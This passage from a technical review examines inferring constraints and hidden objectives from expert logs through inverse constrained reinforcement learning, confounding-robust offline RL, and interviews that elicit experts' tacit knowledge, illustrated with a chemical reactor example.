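| Transformer policy without a constraint | 58.90% | 62.45% |
| Transformer policy with a hand-written constraint | 57.80% | 59.85% |
| Transformer policy with the learned constraint | 60.00% | 65.20% |

Most of the improvement in the score for both drugs comes from switching to a transformer. The learned constraint adds 1.1 points to that score, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. It adds 2.75 points for vasopressors alone.

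The measure has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's comparison of doses and deaths. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so a policy can score well by recommending low doses. The hand-written constraint, for example, produced a policy that never recommended a vasopressor. That policy would be disastrous for patients in septic shock, but it still scored 59.85% for vasopressors.

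Other evaluations gave conflicting results. The policy with the learned constraint ranked first of ten, at −3.51, under the type of weighting used for the AI Clinician. The doubly robust estimate, another standard method, placed it last at −3.08, behind random dosing (−0.35) and always giving the maximum dose (−0.19). The learned costs also rose with patients' lactate and risk of death. Fang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the constraint captures unsafe states, but a network that had only learned to recognize very ill patients would show the same pattern.

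### Testing small changes to what the experts did

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) presents Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), a method that infers an unknown constraint from safe records alone. It first learns from the experts' records how the system responds to actions. It then makes small random changes to the actions in short stretches of those records and uses the learned model to predict the results. If an altered stretch would have earned more reward than the original, including the estimated reward after the stretch ends, the method treats it as a violation of the unknown constraint.

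The justification is a short proof by contradiction. If the altered version had been allowed, the expert could have followed it and then continued as well as possible, for a higher total. But an expert who was already doing as well as the constraint allows couldn't have done better, so the altered version must break the constraint somewhere. The proof assumes a perfect expert and perfect predictions, and neither is realistic. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the altered versions against the true constraints in five robot simulations and found that 92% to 100% of them contained a violation.

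The altered versions can't determine where the boundary should be. A constraint trained on them alone rejected every step in separate test data, including the safe ones. CF-KKT therefore also uses the experts' own records, which should satisfy the constraint and approximately meet the optimality conditions. Those conditions alone made the constraint too permissive in four of the five simulations. With both sources, the share of steps the constraint allowed was much closer to the correct share.

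In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions that CF-KKT inferred overlapped the true ones by 71% on average, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. The average overlap was 43% for ICSDICE and 38% for SMODICE, an imitation method that the researchers adapted for the comparison. The next table shows the robot results as the average number of steps per 1,000 that violated the constraint.

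| Robot | Hidden limit | SMODICE | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 86.8 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Joint speeds | 124.2 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 82.9 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Backward position | 313.1 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 37.6 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five tasks, although the HalfCheetah results varied so much between training runs that the difference there could be chance. SMODICE had the fewest violations on Walker but earned much less reward. CF-KKT's advantage is more impressive because it inferred its constraints from 50,000 expert steps, while the other methods also had 200,000 steps from worse policies.

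The final robot policies still learned partly from those 200,000 steps, after removal of the ones that the inferred constraint classified as unsafe. A plant with only careful operators could infer a constraint this way, but it would need another way to train the policy. All these results come from simulations in which the researchers knew the reward exactly.

On the reactor, the method would classify 177 °C as a violation because it gives half a point more yield than 176 °C. But the method also assumes that everything in the log is allowed, and the log contains many batches that reached 177 °C by accident. Treating the whole log as the operators' deliberate choices would therefore make 177 °C both forbidden and allowed.

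### The reward the experts were maximizing

ICRL requires the reward that the experts were maximizing. In the robot simulations, researchers wrote that reward, but a plant has no such formula for its operators. If engineers substitute the new metric, which they already have, and the operators were maximizing something else, ICRL will treat every other reason for a low score as a constraint.

When experts make an error consistently, it looks just like a rule they are following. At the plant where heat does no harm and the operator aims for 176 °C out of habit, the optimality conditions give the same limit as at the plant with impurities. Similarly, supermarket managers who order fewer strawberries after a sellout would seem to be respecting a cap on strawberries.

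A legitimate aim can cause the same mistake. Suppose that above 176 °C, each extra degree costs more in steam than it earns in product. Operators who maximize profit will stop at 176 °C even if no limit exists. An analyst who uses yield rather than profit as the reward will infer a limit. If steam became cheap, the operators would raise the temperature, but a model with the inferred limit would still stop at 176 °C.

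Even a small error in the reward can increase constraint violations. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward in CF-KKT with a network trained to predict it, and violations increased for all five robots. They rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and from 15 to 89 for the ant with limited joint speeds. The optimality conditions depend on how the reward changes when an action changes slightly, and a network can predict rewards accurately while getting those slopes wrong. Training the network to match the true slopes as well reduced the violations, but that requires knowing the true reward.

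Imperfect expert demonstrations can also make the inferred constraint inaccurate. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues specified the type of limit and used their method to estimate its value from one demonstration. The true limit was a position of −3.0 for both HalfCheetah and an ant. The estimate was −2.98 for HalfCheetah but −2.05 for the ant, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well. The inferred limit would have stopped the ant almost a full unit short of the true one.

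Chou and colleagues' early method can handle imperfect demonstrations, as long as they fall short of the best allowed result by no more than a known amount. Suppose the plant assumes that its operators are within two points of the best yield they could safely achieve. Then only temperatures that would beat their 83% by more than two points must be off limits, which means those above 180 °C. This limit is exactly right, but only because the operators gave up two points of yield for their margin. If the plant had assumed four points, the inferred limit would be 184 °C.

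Scobee and Sastry found a better source for the reward in their obstacle experiment. They first recorded people crossing the empty floor and learned from those walks how people preferred to move. They then looked for what changed when the obstacle was there. A plant could do something similar if it had records from a period when a different catalyst kept impurities away. This approach can find only constraints that were absent from the earlier records, because a habit present in both periods would be learned as part of the reward rather than as a constraint.

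Another option is to have people mark bad examples. Burnwal, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) developed an algorithm called OSIL, which learns what to avoid from stored runs that people have labelled undesirable. It doesn't need records of the reward or the safety costs, so nobody has to guess what the experts were maximizing. But the plant must have such runs, and someone must be able to recognize them. A batch that ran at 184 °C and happened to pass its purity test might not look undesirable to anyone.

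### A limit or a penalty

Even with a correct yield formula, one cannot tell from the log whether the operators were respecting a strict limit or weighing yield against a growing risk. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods avoid this ambiguity by assuming a known reward, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey. That assumption rules out the second explanation in advance.

If the two explanations predict the same behavior, researchers might as well use whichever is easier to learn. Standard ICRL has to optimize the policy, the constraint, and the constraint's weight in training, all of which depend on each other. A simpler method combines the constraint and its weight into a correction to the reward, and it performed just as well in early experiments.

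Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward correction that keeps a policy safe where the demonstrations took place may not keep it safe in a new environment. Transferring the constraint itself can largely avoid this problem.

In the reactor, for example, suppose a correction subtracts 0.6 points for each degree above 176 °C. Yield rises by only 0.5 points per degree, so a tuned model stays at 176 °C. If better raw material makes yield rise by 0.8 points per degree, each extra degree is worth 0.2 points after the correction, and the model goes to 190 °C. A strict limit would keep the model at 176 °C in both cases. But if the operators were weighing yield against risk, they might have gone a little above 176 °C with the better material, and the strict limit would prevent that.

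Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraint they had learned from the ant robot to an ant with two disabled legs and to a much simpler robot with a different goal. Both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two rival methods also prevented violations, but the robots earned less reward than they would have with no constraint, apparently because those methods had banned too much. One of the rivals had matched Anwar and colleagues' method on the original robots, so testing a constraint only on the robots it was learned from can miss its flaws.

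The test favored the method in one respect. The simpler robot doesn't have the ant's joints, so the researchers retrained the constraint using only the ant's position, which both robots share. Because the real limit was on position, this removed nothing important and restricted the method to the relevant variable. An analyst who wanted to apply the operators' limit to a new reactor would have to decide whether it concerned temperature, the speed of heating or something about the old vessel. If the new reactor used a catalyst that prevented impurities up to 190 °C, keeping the 176 °C limit would reduce yield by seven points and prevent no failures.

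## What can be concluded when experts knew things the log does not record?

Methods that infer limits from demonstrations usually assume that the log contains whatever the experts were responding to. The reactor's operators also respond to the sound of the coolant pump, which no instrument records. With an unobserved confounder like this, researchers generally can't determine a single value for an action's effect from the log. They can still calculate the range of values consistent with the log, or train a policy that does well even if the true value is among the worst in that range. Narrowing the range to one value requires extra variables that many logs lack.

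### How far a hidden factor could move an estimate

Suppose operators add a stabilizer to half of their batches, and 90% of those batches reach the target yield. Only 70% of the other batches do, so the plant's overall rate is 80%. A manager wants to know what the rate would be if every batch got the stabilizer. If the operators had picked batches at random, the answer would be 90%. But they can see and smell the raw material, and they may have used the stabilizer mainly on batches that seemed promising.

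If we assume nothing about how the experts chose, we can conclude very little from the log. Half the batches got the stabilizer, and those that got it and succeeded make up 45% of all batches. The other half never got it, so anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded with it. The success rate if every batch got the stabilizer could therefore be anywhere from 45% to 95%. That range includes the current 80%, so we can't tell whether the change would help or hurt.

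Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the choice. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, use a common version called the marginal sensitivity model. Let $o(x)$ be the odds of the action given the recorded facts $x$, meaning the probability that the expert took it divided by the probability that the expert did not. Let $o^*(x,u)$ be the odds given the hidden factors $u$ as well. The model assumes that

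$$\frac{o(x)}{\Gamma} \le o^*(x,u) \le \Gamma\, o(x).$$

With $\Gamma = 1$, hidden factors had no influence. With $\Gamma = 2$, they could at most double or halve the odds of the action. The odds of a batch getting the stabilizer were even, so a batch's true probability of getting it could be anywhere from one-third to two-thirds.

To make the treated batches represent all batches, an analyst gives each treated batch a weight of 1 divided by its probability of treatment. Without hidden factors, every weight is 2. With $\Gamma = 2$, the weights can range from 1.5 to 3, but they must still average 2 because half of all batches are treated. Giving the failures a weight of 3 produces the lowest estimate. The successes then have an average weight of $(2 - 0.1 \times 3)/0.9 \approx 1.89$, and the estimated success rate is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1.89 = 0.85$. Giving the failures a weight of 1.5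 produces the highest estimate, 0.925.

| Assumption about hidden factors | Success rate with stabilizer in every batch |
|---|---|
| No influence ($\Gamma = 1$) | 90% |
| $\Gamma = 2$ | 85% to 92.5% |
| $\Gamma = 3$ | 80% to 93.3% |
| No assumption | 45% to 95% |

The case for using the stabilizer everywhere holds until $\Gamma$ reaches 3, where the low end falls to the plant's current rate.

An earlier method, which Dorn and Guo improved on, does not require the weights to average 2 and would give a wider range of 82% to 95% for $\Gamma = 2$. Dorn and Guo warn that a conclusion can look fragile just because the method produces needlessly wide ranges.

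Choosing $\Gamma$ is harder, since nobody can estimate it from the log. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose it based on their prior beliefs about how much confounding there is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) distinguishes whether the data support a precise estimate from whether the assumptions make it an estimate of the right quantity. Ten times as many batches would make the estimates more precise, but the range for $\Gamma = 2$ would still be 85% to 92.5%.

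Experts who respond consistently to unrecorded knowledge are particularly difficult to analyze. Operators lower the target to 172 °C whenever they hear pump trouble, and only then. The hidden factor moves the probability of that action from 0 to 1, which no finite $\Gamma$ allows. Sensitivity analysis works best when hidden knowledge only makes an action more or less likely. If it fully determines the action, the analyst can report only the range that holds without any assumptions.

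Hidden factors can reverse a conclusion in practice. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, describe a large American project that ran both an observational study and a randomized trial of hormone replacement therapy. In the observational study, women who took hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, the researchers had to stop the hormone treatment early because the women receiving it had dangerously higher rates of heart disease. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

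Kallus and Zhou propose learning a policy $\pi$ that improves on a baseline $\pi_0$, such as treating nobody, by as much as possible in the worst case:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{w \in W_\Gamma} \; \big[V_w(\pi) - V_w(\pi_0)\big].$$

$W_\Gamma$ is the set of weights that $\Gamma$ allows, and $V_w$ is a policy's estimated value under the weights $w$. If no policy beats the baseline in the worst case, the method keeps the baseline. In partly simulated tests based on the hormone study, the method could improve on the baseline under realistic confounding, while ordinary learning from the same data did harm.

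### Why the range widens with every decision

Most treatments and production runs involve a series of decisions, and small biases compound. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) show this in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* with an example in which actions have no effect. A hidden coin toss alone determines whether a run succeeds, so every policy has a true success rate of 50%. But the decision maker can see the coin. Suppose, for illustration, that they choose action 1 at each step with probability two-thirds if the coin is favorable and one-third if it is not.

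An analyst who can't see the coin evaluates the policy of always choosing action 1 from the runs in which the expert did so. After $T$ decisions, the odds that such a run had a favorable coin are $2^T$ to 1. The policy's estimated success rate is therefore 67% for one decision, 97% for five and 99.9% for ten. Never choosing action 1 would appear to succeed 0.1% of the time over ten decisions. Logging more runs would not correct these estimates.

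The ranges from sensitivity analysis widen as runs get longer, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps. If each step's weight can be from 1.5 to 3 instead of 2, the product over ten steps can be from about 6% of its nominal value to 58 times that value. The AI Clinician's sepsis records had up to 18 steps per patient.

Useful ranges therefore require stronger assumptions about the hidden factor. Namkoong and colleagues assume that it influenced only one decision, at a known step. In their sepsis simulation, unrecorded illnesses affect whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, and afterwards the staff follow protocols based on recorded measurements. The researchers generated data with a $\Gamma$ of 5. (Their $\Gamma$ compares the odds under two values of the hidden factor, so its scale differs slightly from Dorn and Guo's.) Using their method, they could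 still conclude that giving antibiotics was better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, compared with 1.75 using a cruder calculation.

They also simulated two programs to help children with autism speak. With a $\Gamma$ of 2, ordinary evaluation rated the worse program higher, and the new method showed that confounding could explain that program's apparent advantage.

The assumption that only one decision is confounded is doubtful for real sepsis records. When doctors switch a dying patient to comfort care, an unrecorded goal affects treatment late in the stay, possibly over several decisions. Namkoong and colleagues say that even two to five confounded decisions would need a different approach.

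Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow hidden factors at every step but assume that past actions do not influence them. A hidden factor could be a fixed trait of the patient or something that varies independently from step to step, such as the wind. Under this assumption, they can bound how often a policy reaches each recorded situation in the long run without multiplying weights along a run. At the reactor, the assumption would hold for the quality of each delivery of raw material, but not for wear in the coolant pump if hot batches cause it. Kallus and Zhou recommend using such results to decide whether to collect more data or run a randomized trial, not as a replacement for either.

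### Learning from the worst case

A learning algorithm can use the low end of the range directly. For this purpose, Li and colleagues, who trained programs on masked recordings of Pong, changed the Bellman equation, the standard rule for calculating the value of an action from the values of the situations that may follow it. Their lower bound on the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = P(a \mid s)\Big(\tilde r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\big]\Big) + \big(1-P(a \mid s)\big)\Big(r_{\min} + \gamma \min_{s'} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big).$$

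The first part of the formula covers the times when the demonstrator chose $a$, and uses the average recorded reward $\tilde r$ and the situations that followed. The second part covers the times when the demonstrator chose something else, and assumes that $a$ would have earned the lowest possible reward $r_{\min}$ and led to the worst possible situation. The formula does not require $\Gamma$. For the stabilizer, where there is a single decision and the reward is 0 or 1, it gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.45$, the low end of the range obtained with no assumption.

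Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, trains a neural network to approximate this bound. For each recorded step, it updates the values of all the available actions:

1. For the action the demonstrator took, the new target is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next situation.
2. For every other action, the target is the lowest possible reward plus the discounted value of the worst situation found in a random sample.

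Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on 12 Atari games with parts of the screen masked. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04, while an ordinary algorithm trained on the same kind of recordings averaged 0.10. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, despite seeing less of the screen. In Gopher, where a farmer protects carrots, the demonstrator followed the gopher's movements underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see the tunnels, so it waited near the middle of the field and moved only when the gopher was digging its way out. It scored 7,327 points, compared with the demonstrator's 5,481.

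These games suited the method because the researchers masked areas that the demonstrator watched but that a good player could do without. But a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient may be indispensable. The demonstrator also kept supplying new play during training, which is impossible with a fixed log.

The bound strongly favors common actions. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, an action that experts chose 20% of the time can't have a bound above 0.2, even if it always worked, while one that they chose 80% of the time with a 70% success rate has a bound of 0.56. A policy trained this way on a single decision would mostly repeat the experts' usual choice, for much the same reason as a policy trained with pessimism.

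Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the corresponding upper bound to guide a robot that will later practise for itself. Replacing the worst case with the best case gives an optimistic value for each situation, and the robot earns a bonus for moving toward situations with higher values. In one test, a simulated hopping robot lacked one of its 11 measurements, the angle of its thigh joint, and ordinary training achieved less than half the performance possible with all 11. Across a set of such tasks, the bonuses worked better than ordinary training or bonuses that ignored confounding. To handle continuous movements, the researchers had to replace parts of the equation with approximations that its guarantee does not cover. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* notes that earlier methods for combining a log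 with later practice assume there are no unobserved confounders. A plant that can't let a model practise on its reactor could use this approach only in a simulator.

### Disagreement between models that fit the log

Assuming the worst about every action is often too cautious. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, penalize an action only to the extent that plausible explanations of the log give different predictions for it. For example, suppose the log shows that half the batches got the stabilizer, and that 90% of those succeeded, compared with 70% of the rest. The operators may have picked batches at random, in which case the stabilizer caused the improvement. Or they may have picked the batches with the best raw material, and the stabilizer does nothing. Both explanations fit the log perfectly, but if every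 batch gets the stabilizer, the first predicts a 90% success rate and the second predicts 80%.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train several models of the log. Each includes a hidden variable that stays fixed during a run and can affect both the expert's choices and the results. The models differ in the size of this variable and in other details.
2. Use each model to predict the value of the actions that the new policy might take.
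3. Measure the variance of the predictions across models. Pace and colleagues call this delphic uncertainty.
4. Subtract a multiple of it from each action's value while training with an ordinary offline RL algorithm.

More data reduces ordinary statistical uncertainty. In a simulation of sepsis, however, it did not reduce delphic uncertainty, which grew as the confounding got stronger.

They also used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays to learn doses of fluids and vasopressors. To create known confounding, they hid up to 14 facts about each patient from the algorithms, then used those facts to evaluate the resulting policies. The table gives the estimated scores, where higher is better. CQL is the offline RL algorithm they added their penalty to.

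| Hidden from the algorithms | Cloning | CQL | CQL with delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Age | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| All 14 facts | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

With no extra facts hidden, CQL beat cloning by 2.8 points. Hiding all 14 facts removed that advantage, and the penalty restored one of about the same size. But the penalized policy still scored 5.4 points lower than it did with the facts, so the penalty was a poor substitute for recording them. The scores are estimates from old records, which lack other things that doctors knew. Six clinicians compared the policies' recommended treatments without knowing which policy had produced them, and their preferences supported the same conclusion.

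The experiment also suggests how large $\Gamma$ can be. Pace and colleagues measured the largest factor by which hidden facts changed the probability of any treatment in any situation. It was 48 for age alone and about 200 for all 14 facts. These extremes may come from rare situations, and they compare probabilities instead of odds. Still, they are large enough that an analyst needs a good reason to assume a $\Gamma$ of 2 for hospital records.

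Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because Pace and colleagues could train only a small selection of the possible models, and all of them might miss the true explanation.

### Instruments and proxies

An instrument can sometimes turn the range into a single estimate. *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) requires the instrument to be related to the action and independent of everything else that influences the outcome.

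Suppose the stabilizer is scarce in half of the weeks because of problems at the supplier. In those weeks, operators add it to 30% of batches and 78% of all batches reach the target yield. In ordinary weeks, they add it to 70% and 82% reach the target. Raising the share of treated batches by 40 percentage points raised the success rate by 4 points, so the stabilizer improves a batch's chance of success by about

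$$\frac{0.82 - 0.78}{0.70 - 0.30} = 0.10.$$

Half of the 20-point difference between the 90% and 70% success rates came from the operators' choice of batches. If the stabilizer's effect is the same for every batch, using it everywhere would give a success rate of 85%.

Analysts can't confirm from the log that the second condition holds. If the supplier's problems also delayed good raw material, the estimated effect of the stabilizer would include the effect of the material.

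For sequences of decisions, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses instruments to derive a new Bellman equation for effects that cannot be identified from the log alone. *Statistical Estimation of Confounded Linear MDPs* (2022) shows that a policy's true value can generally be identified when instruments are available. A plant would need a suitable source of variation to serve as an instrument for each kind of decision.

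A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden factor. The pump's electric current, for example, might rise when the pump labours. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, show what a proxy has to repair. If $u$ is the hidden factor and $R$ is the reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,do(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a,u]\,P(u \mid s).$$

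The first average uses the mix of hidden conditions in which experts chose the action. The second uses the mix that occurs in general, which is right for a policy that will act without knowing $u$. A proxy helps the analyst get from the first to the second. In the researchers' own tests, an offline method that adjusted for proxies earned 65% more reward under confounding. But Kallus and Zhou point out that such methods need, in effect, a proxy for every unobserved confounder, so recording the pump's current would not help with the smell of the raw material.

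Liao and colleagues combine logs from several sites to learn a policy for a different one, since one site may have a good instrument and another a good proxy. They use a causal diagram that marks which relations differ between sites to work out whether the effects at the new site can be calculated from the existing logs. They also use negative controls, which are variables that share the hidden factor but have no direct causal link to the action or to the outcome. They then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across the estimates that fit the data. In the simplest setting, the gap between this policy and the best one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the amount of data. That guarantee depends on the diagram being right. If an engineer assumed that two reactors responded to heat in the same way, when one had an older vessel, the result would be precise but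 would not apply to the intended reactor.

### A correct effect on an incomplete metric

All of these methods correct the estimated effect of an action on the outcome the analyst chose, but they do not reveal an objective the analyst left out. The forecast of a 90% yield at 190 °C was already correct, and a randomized trial that measured only yield would confirm it. Knowing $\mathbb{E}[\text{yield} \mid s, do(a)]$ exactly does not determine $\mathbb{E}[\text{purity} \mid s, do(a)]$.

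A hidden objective need not involve confounding. Suppose operators omit the stabilizer from some batches only because it leaves a residue that the customers for those batches can't tolerate. The log does not record the customer, but the customer has no effect on yield and so does not confound it. A simple comparison of yield between treated and untreated batches is therefore accurate. An analyst could correctly set $\Gamma = 1$, but then recommend the stabilizer for every batch and so send product containing the residue to the customers the operators were protecting.

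Recording the customer would not necessarily help. The customer affects yield only through whether a batch gets the stabilizer, which makes it an excellent instrument for estimating the stabilizer's effect on yield. An analyst could make that estimate without ever asking why the operators treated those customers differently.

The worst-case methods may protect an omitted objective by accident, because they favor what experts usually did. Because no operator ever chose 190 °C, Causal-DQN's bound would give it the lowest possible value, even at the plant where heat does no harm.

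If someone identifies the missing objective and the plant starts to measure it, analysts can apply the same methods to it too. They could estimate a range for the stabilizer's effect on residue as well as on yield. But they first have to learn that residue matters, and they can't learn this from ExpertTest because it covers only the outcome they already measure.

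## What can be learned by asking the experts?

Operators who omit the stabilizer because some customers can't tolerate its residue could explain this in one sentence if asked. But people can't put everything they know into words, and some of the reasons they give are wrong.

The first difficulty is that, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes several reasons for this in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Some knowledge is what he calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but haven't, because nobody asked, they assumed everyone knew, or they wanted to keep it to themselves. The operators' reason for omitting the stabilizer is an example. Another is much of what delivery drivers know about traffic and parking, which route planners' formulas omit, according to *Probability estimation and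 structured output prediction for learning preferences* (Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues, 2022). An interviewer can get this kind of knowledge by asking for it.

Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and senses, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. An interviewer can learn that operators listen to the coolant pump and what they do when it labours, but probably not how to recognize the sound. To log the sound, the plant would need a microphone or a button for operators to press when they hear it.

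Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. A cyclist in traffic needs balance, but also has to know how cyclists and drivers in that city treat each other, and these conventions change. In a plant, this knowledge might include how far a shift can depart from a written rule before anyone objects. One operator can describe part of this knowledge, but learning the rest requires spending time with the group.

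### The critical decision method

Cognitive task analysis is a family of more than 100 methods for finding out what experts notice, judge and decide (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019, *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*). In the critical decision method, one of the most widely used, an interviewer asks an expert detailed questions about a real, unusual incident that the expert recalls. A systematic review, *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, found 36 studies that used this method, more than for any other.

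The interviewer should first read the manuals. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, gives the example of a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, where it would have made no sense to spend an expert's time on "What is limestone?" The interview then has four main steps:

1. Choose a difficult incident. For *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases*, ten specialists each described a recent case that had been hard to diagnose or treat.
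2. Build a timeline. The expert tells the story, the interviewer writes down what happened and when, and the expert corrects it.
3. Go through the timeline again and ask, at each point, what the expert noticed, where the information came from, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered doing.
4. Ask what a novice would have missed. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition* describes such cues as a particular target of the method.

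Suppose a reactor operator recalls a night when the pump laboured. The timeline shows that the operator heard it at 2:10 and lowered the target temperature to 172 °C five minutes later. Asked about other options, the operator says that stopping the batch would have wasted the material, and that staying at 176 °C was risky because the temperature was about to swing and the product "goes off" above 180 °C. A new operator would have trusted the gauge, which still looked normal. In a few minutes, the interviewer has learned the approximate limit, along with a cue and an outcome that the log doesn't record. Inferring that limit from the log required data from two operating conditions and an assumption about how the operators chose their margin.

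### Cues that were missing from the textbooks

The best-known use of the method is a 1993 study by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter. They interviewed expert nurses in neonatal intensive care about babies in whom the nurses had recognized early sepsis. Zehnder and colleagues report that 36% of the cues behind these correct diagnoses did not appear in the medical literature or in training materials. The missing cues included poor muscle tone, swelling and what the nurses called "sick eyes". Educators later added them to textbooks and training materials.

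*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes a similar study in more detail. The study was about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of small newborns that kills 20% to 40% of those who develop it. Nineteen nurses from three hospitals were each interviewed for one and a half to two hours. They first described a baby they had correctly suspected of having the disease. The interviewers also asked about a false alarm and a case in which the nurse had missed the early signs.

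Textbooks mostly listed the signs without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses considered which signs appeared together. One or two early digestive signs, such as a swelling belly, made them slightly concerned, so they looked for others. If two or more came with signs of infection, such as a change in color or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge so that the baby's feeding could stop. A late sign, such as a discolored abdomen, meant the baby needed immediate attention. The nurses also judged each sign against that baby's history.

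A feeding log would show only that feeding stopped. A model tuned to make babies gain weight faster would count each pause as a loss, and it could not learn to make exceptions based on how a baby looked if nobody had recorded that.

Neither study establishes how well the new cues predict disease. A nurse who knows that a baby turned out to have sepsis may remember the signs that fit and forget the others. Militello notes that all the early signs of the bowel disease are likely to appear at some point during any infant's stay. Asking about false alarms helps, but measuring a cue's value requires recording it for healthy babies too. Militello also found few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five less experienced ones. Those five had all worked as nurses for at least two years, which may be long enough to learn these strategies.

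### How much experts leave out

Experts omit a great deal when they describe their work without help. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured this for cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps made with the help of three other surgeons.

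| Type of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted in teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 |
| Actions | 27 | 14 |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 |

The experts explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. They left out decisions most often, and decisions are where a hidden objective is most likely to matter.

In later interviews, the same three experts described 20 of the 46 steps unprompted and 31 after prompting, an increase from 44% to 66%. The true coverage may be lower, because the list would omit any step that none of the surgeons could put into words. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compared ways of getting surgeons to describe inserting a shunt in the femoral artery, and found that cognitive task analysis produced descriptions about 70% more complete.

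Even a prompted expert missed a third of the steps, so a plant should interview several operators. According to *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response*, further interviews usually add little after five or six experts. That is a rule of thumb, and five operators trained under the same supervisor may all omit the same thing.

Some of what experts leave out is visible in their behavior. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used a collection of conversations in which a child makes a mistake in mathematics, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to write its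 own guide. They then had 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics reply to new mistakes, most with one of several guides and some with none.

GPT-4o graded the replies from 0 to 10. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The gap was 0.43 with the guide from the interviews, and it disappeared (−0.09) with the guide from the conversations. The replies improved most clearly in how caring they were. The expert tutors had mentioned encouragement only as one of ten options within a step, whereas the model's guide had tutors begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement.

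The grades may reflect something other than expertise, because in a related test GPT-4o gave higher ratings to replies it had written with the conversation-based guide than to the experts' own. However, Cho and colleagues got consistent findings with other models. The task also suited the method, because a tutor's written reply is the whole action and each expert reply came with a novice's for comparison. A language model reading the reactor log could report that operators stay near 176 °C, but it would have to guess about purity.

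### Invented reasons and official rules

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson raised a more serious objection in a paper whose title, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reversed Polanyi's phrase. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would.

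An operator who aims for 176 °C out of habit could therefore sincerely say that this temperature protects the product. If an operator who is avoiding impurities would mention purity 90% of the time, and one following habit would invent that reason 30% of the time, then an answer that mentions purity triples the odds that the operator is avoiding impurities. That is far from proof, but the log of temperatures and yields doesn't change the odds at all. Asking more operators adds less evidence than it seems to if they have all heard the same explanation.

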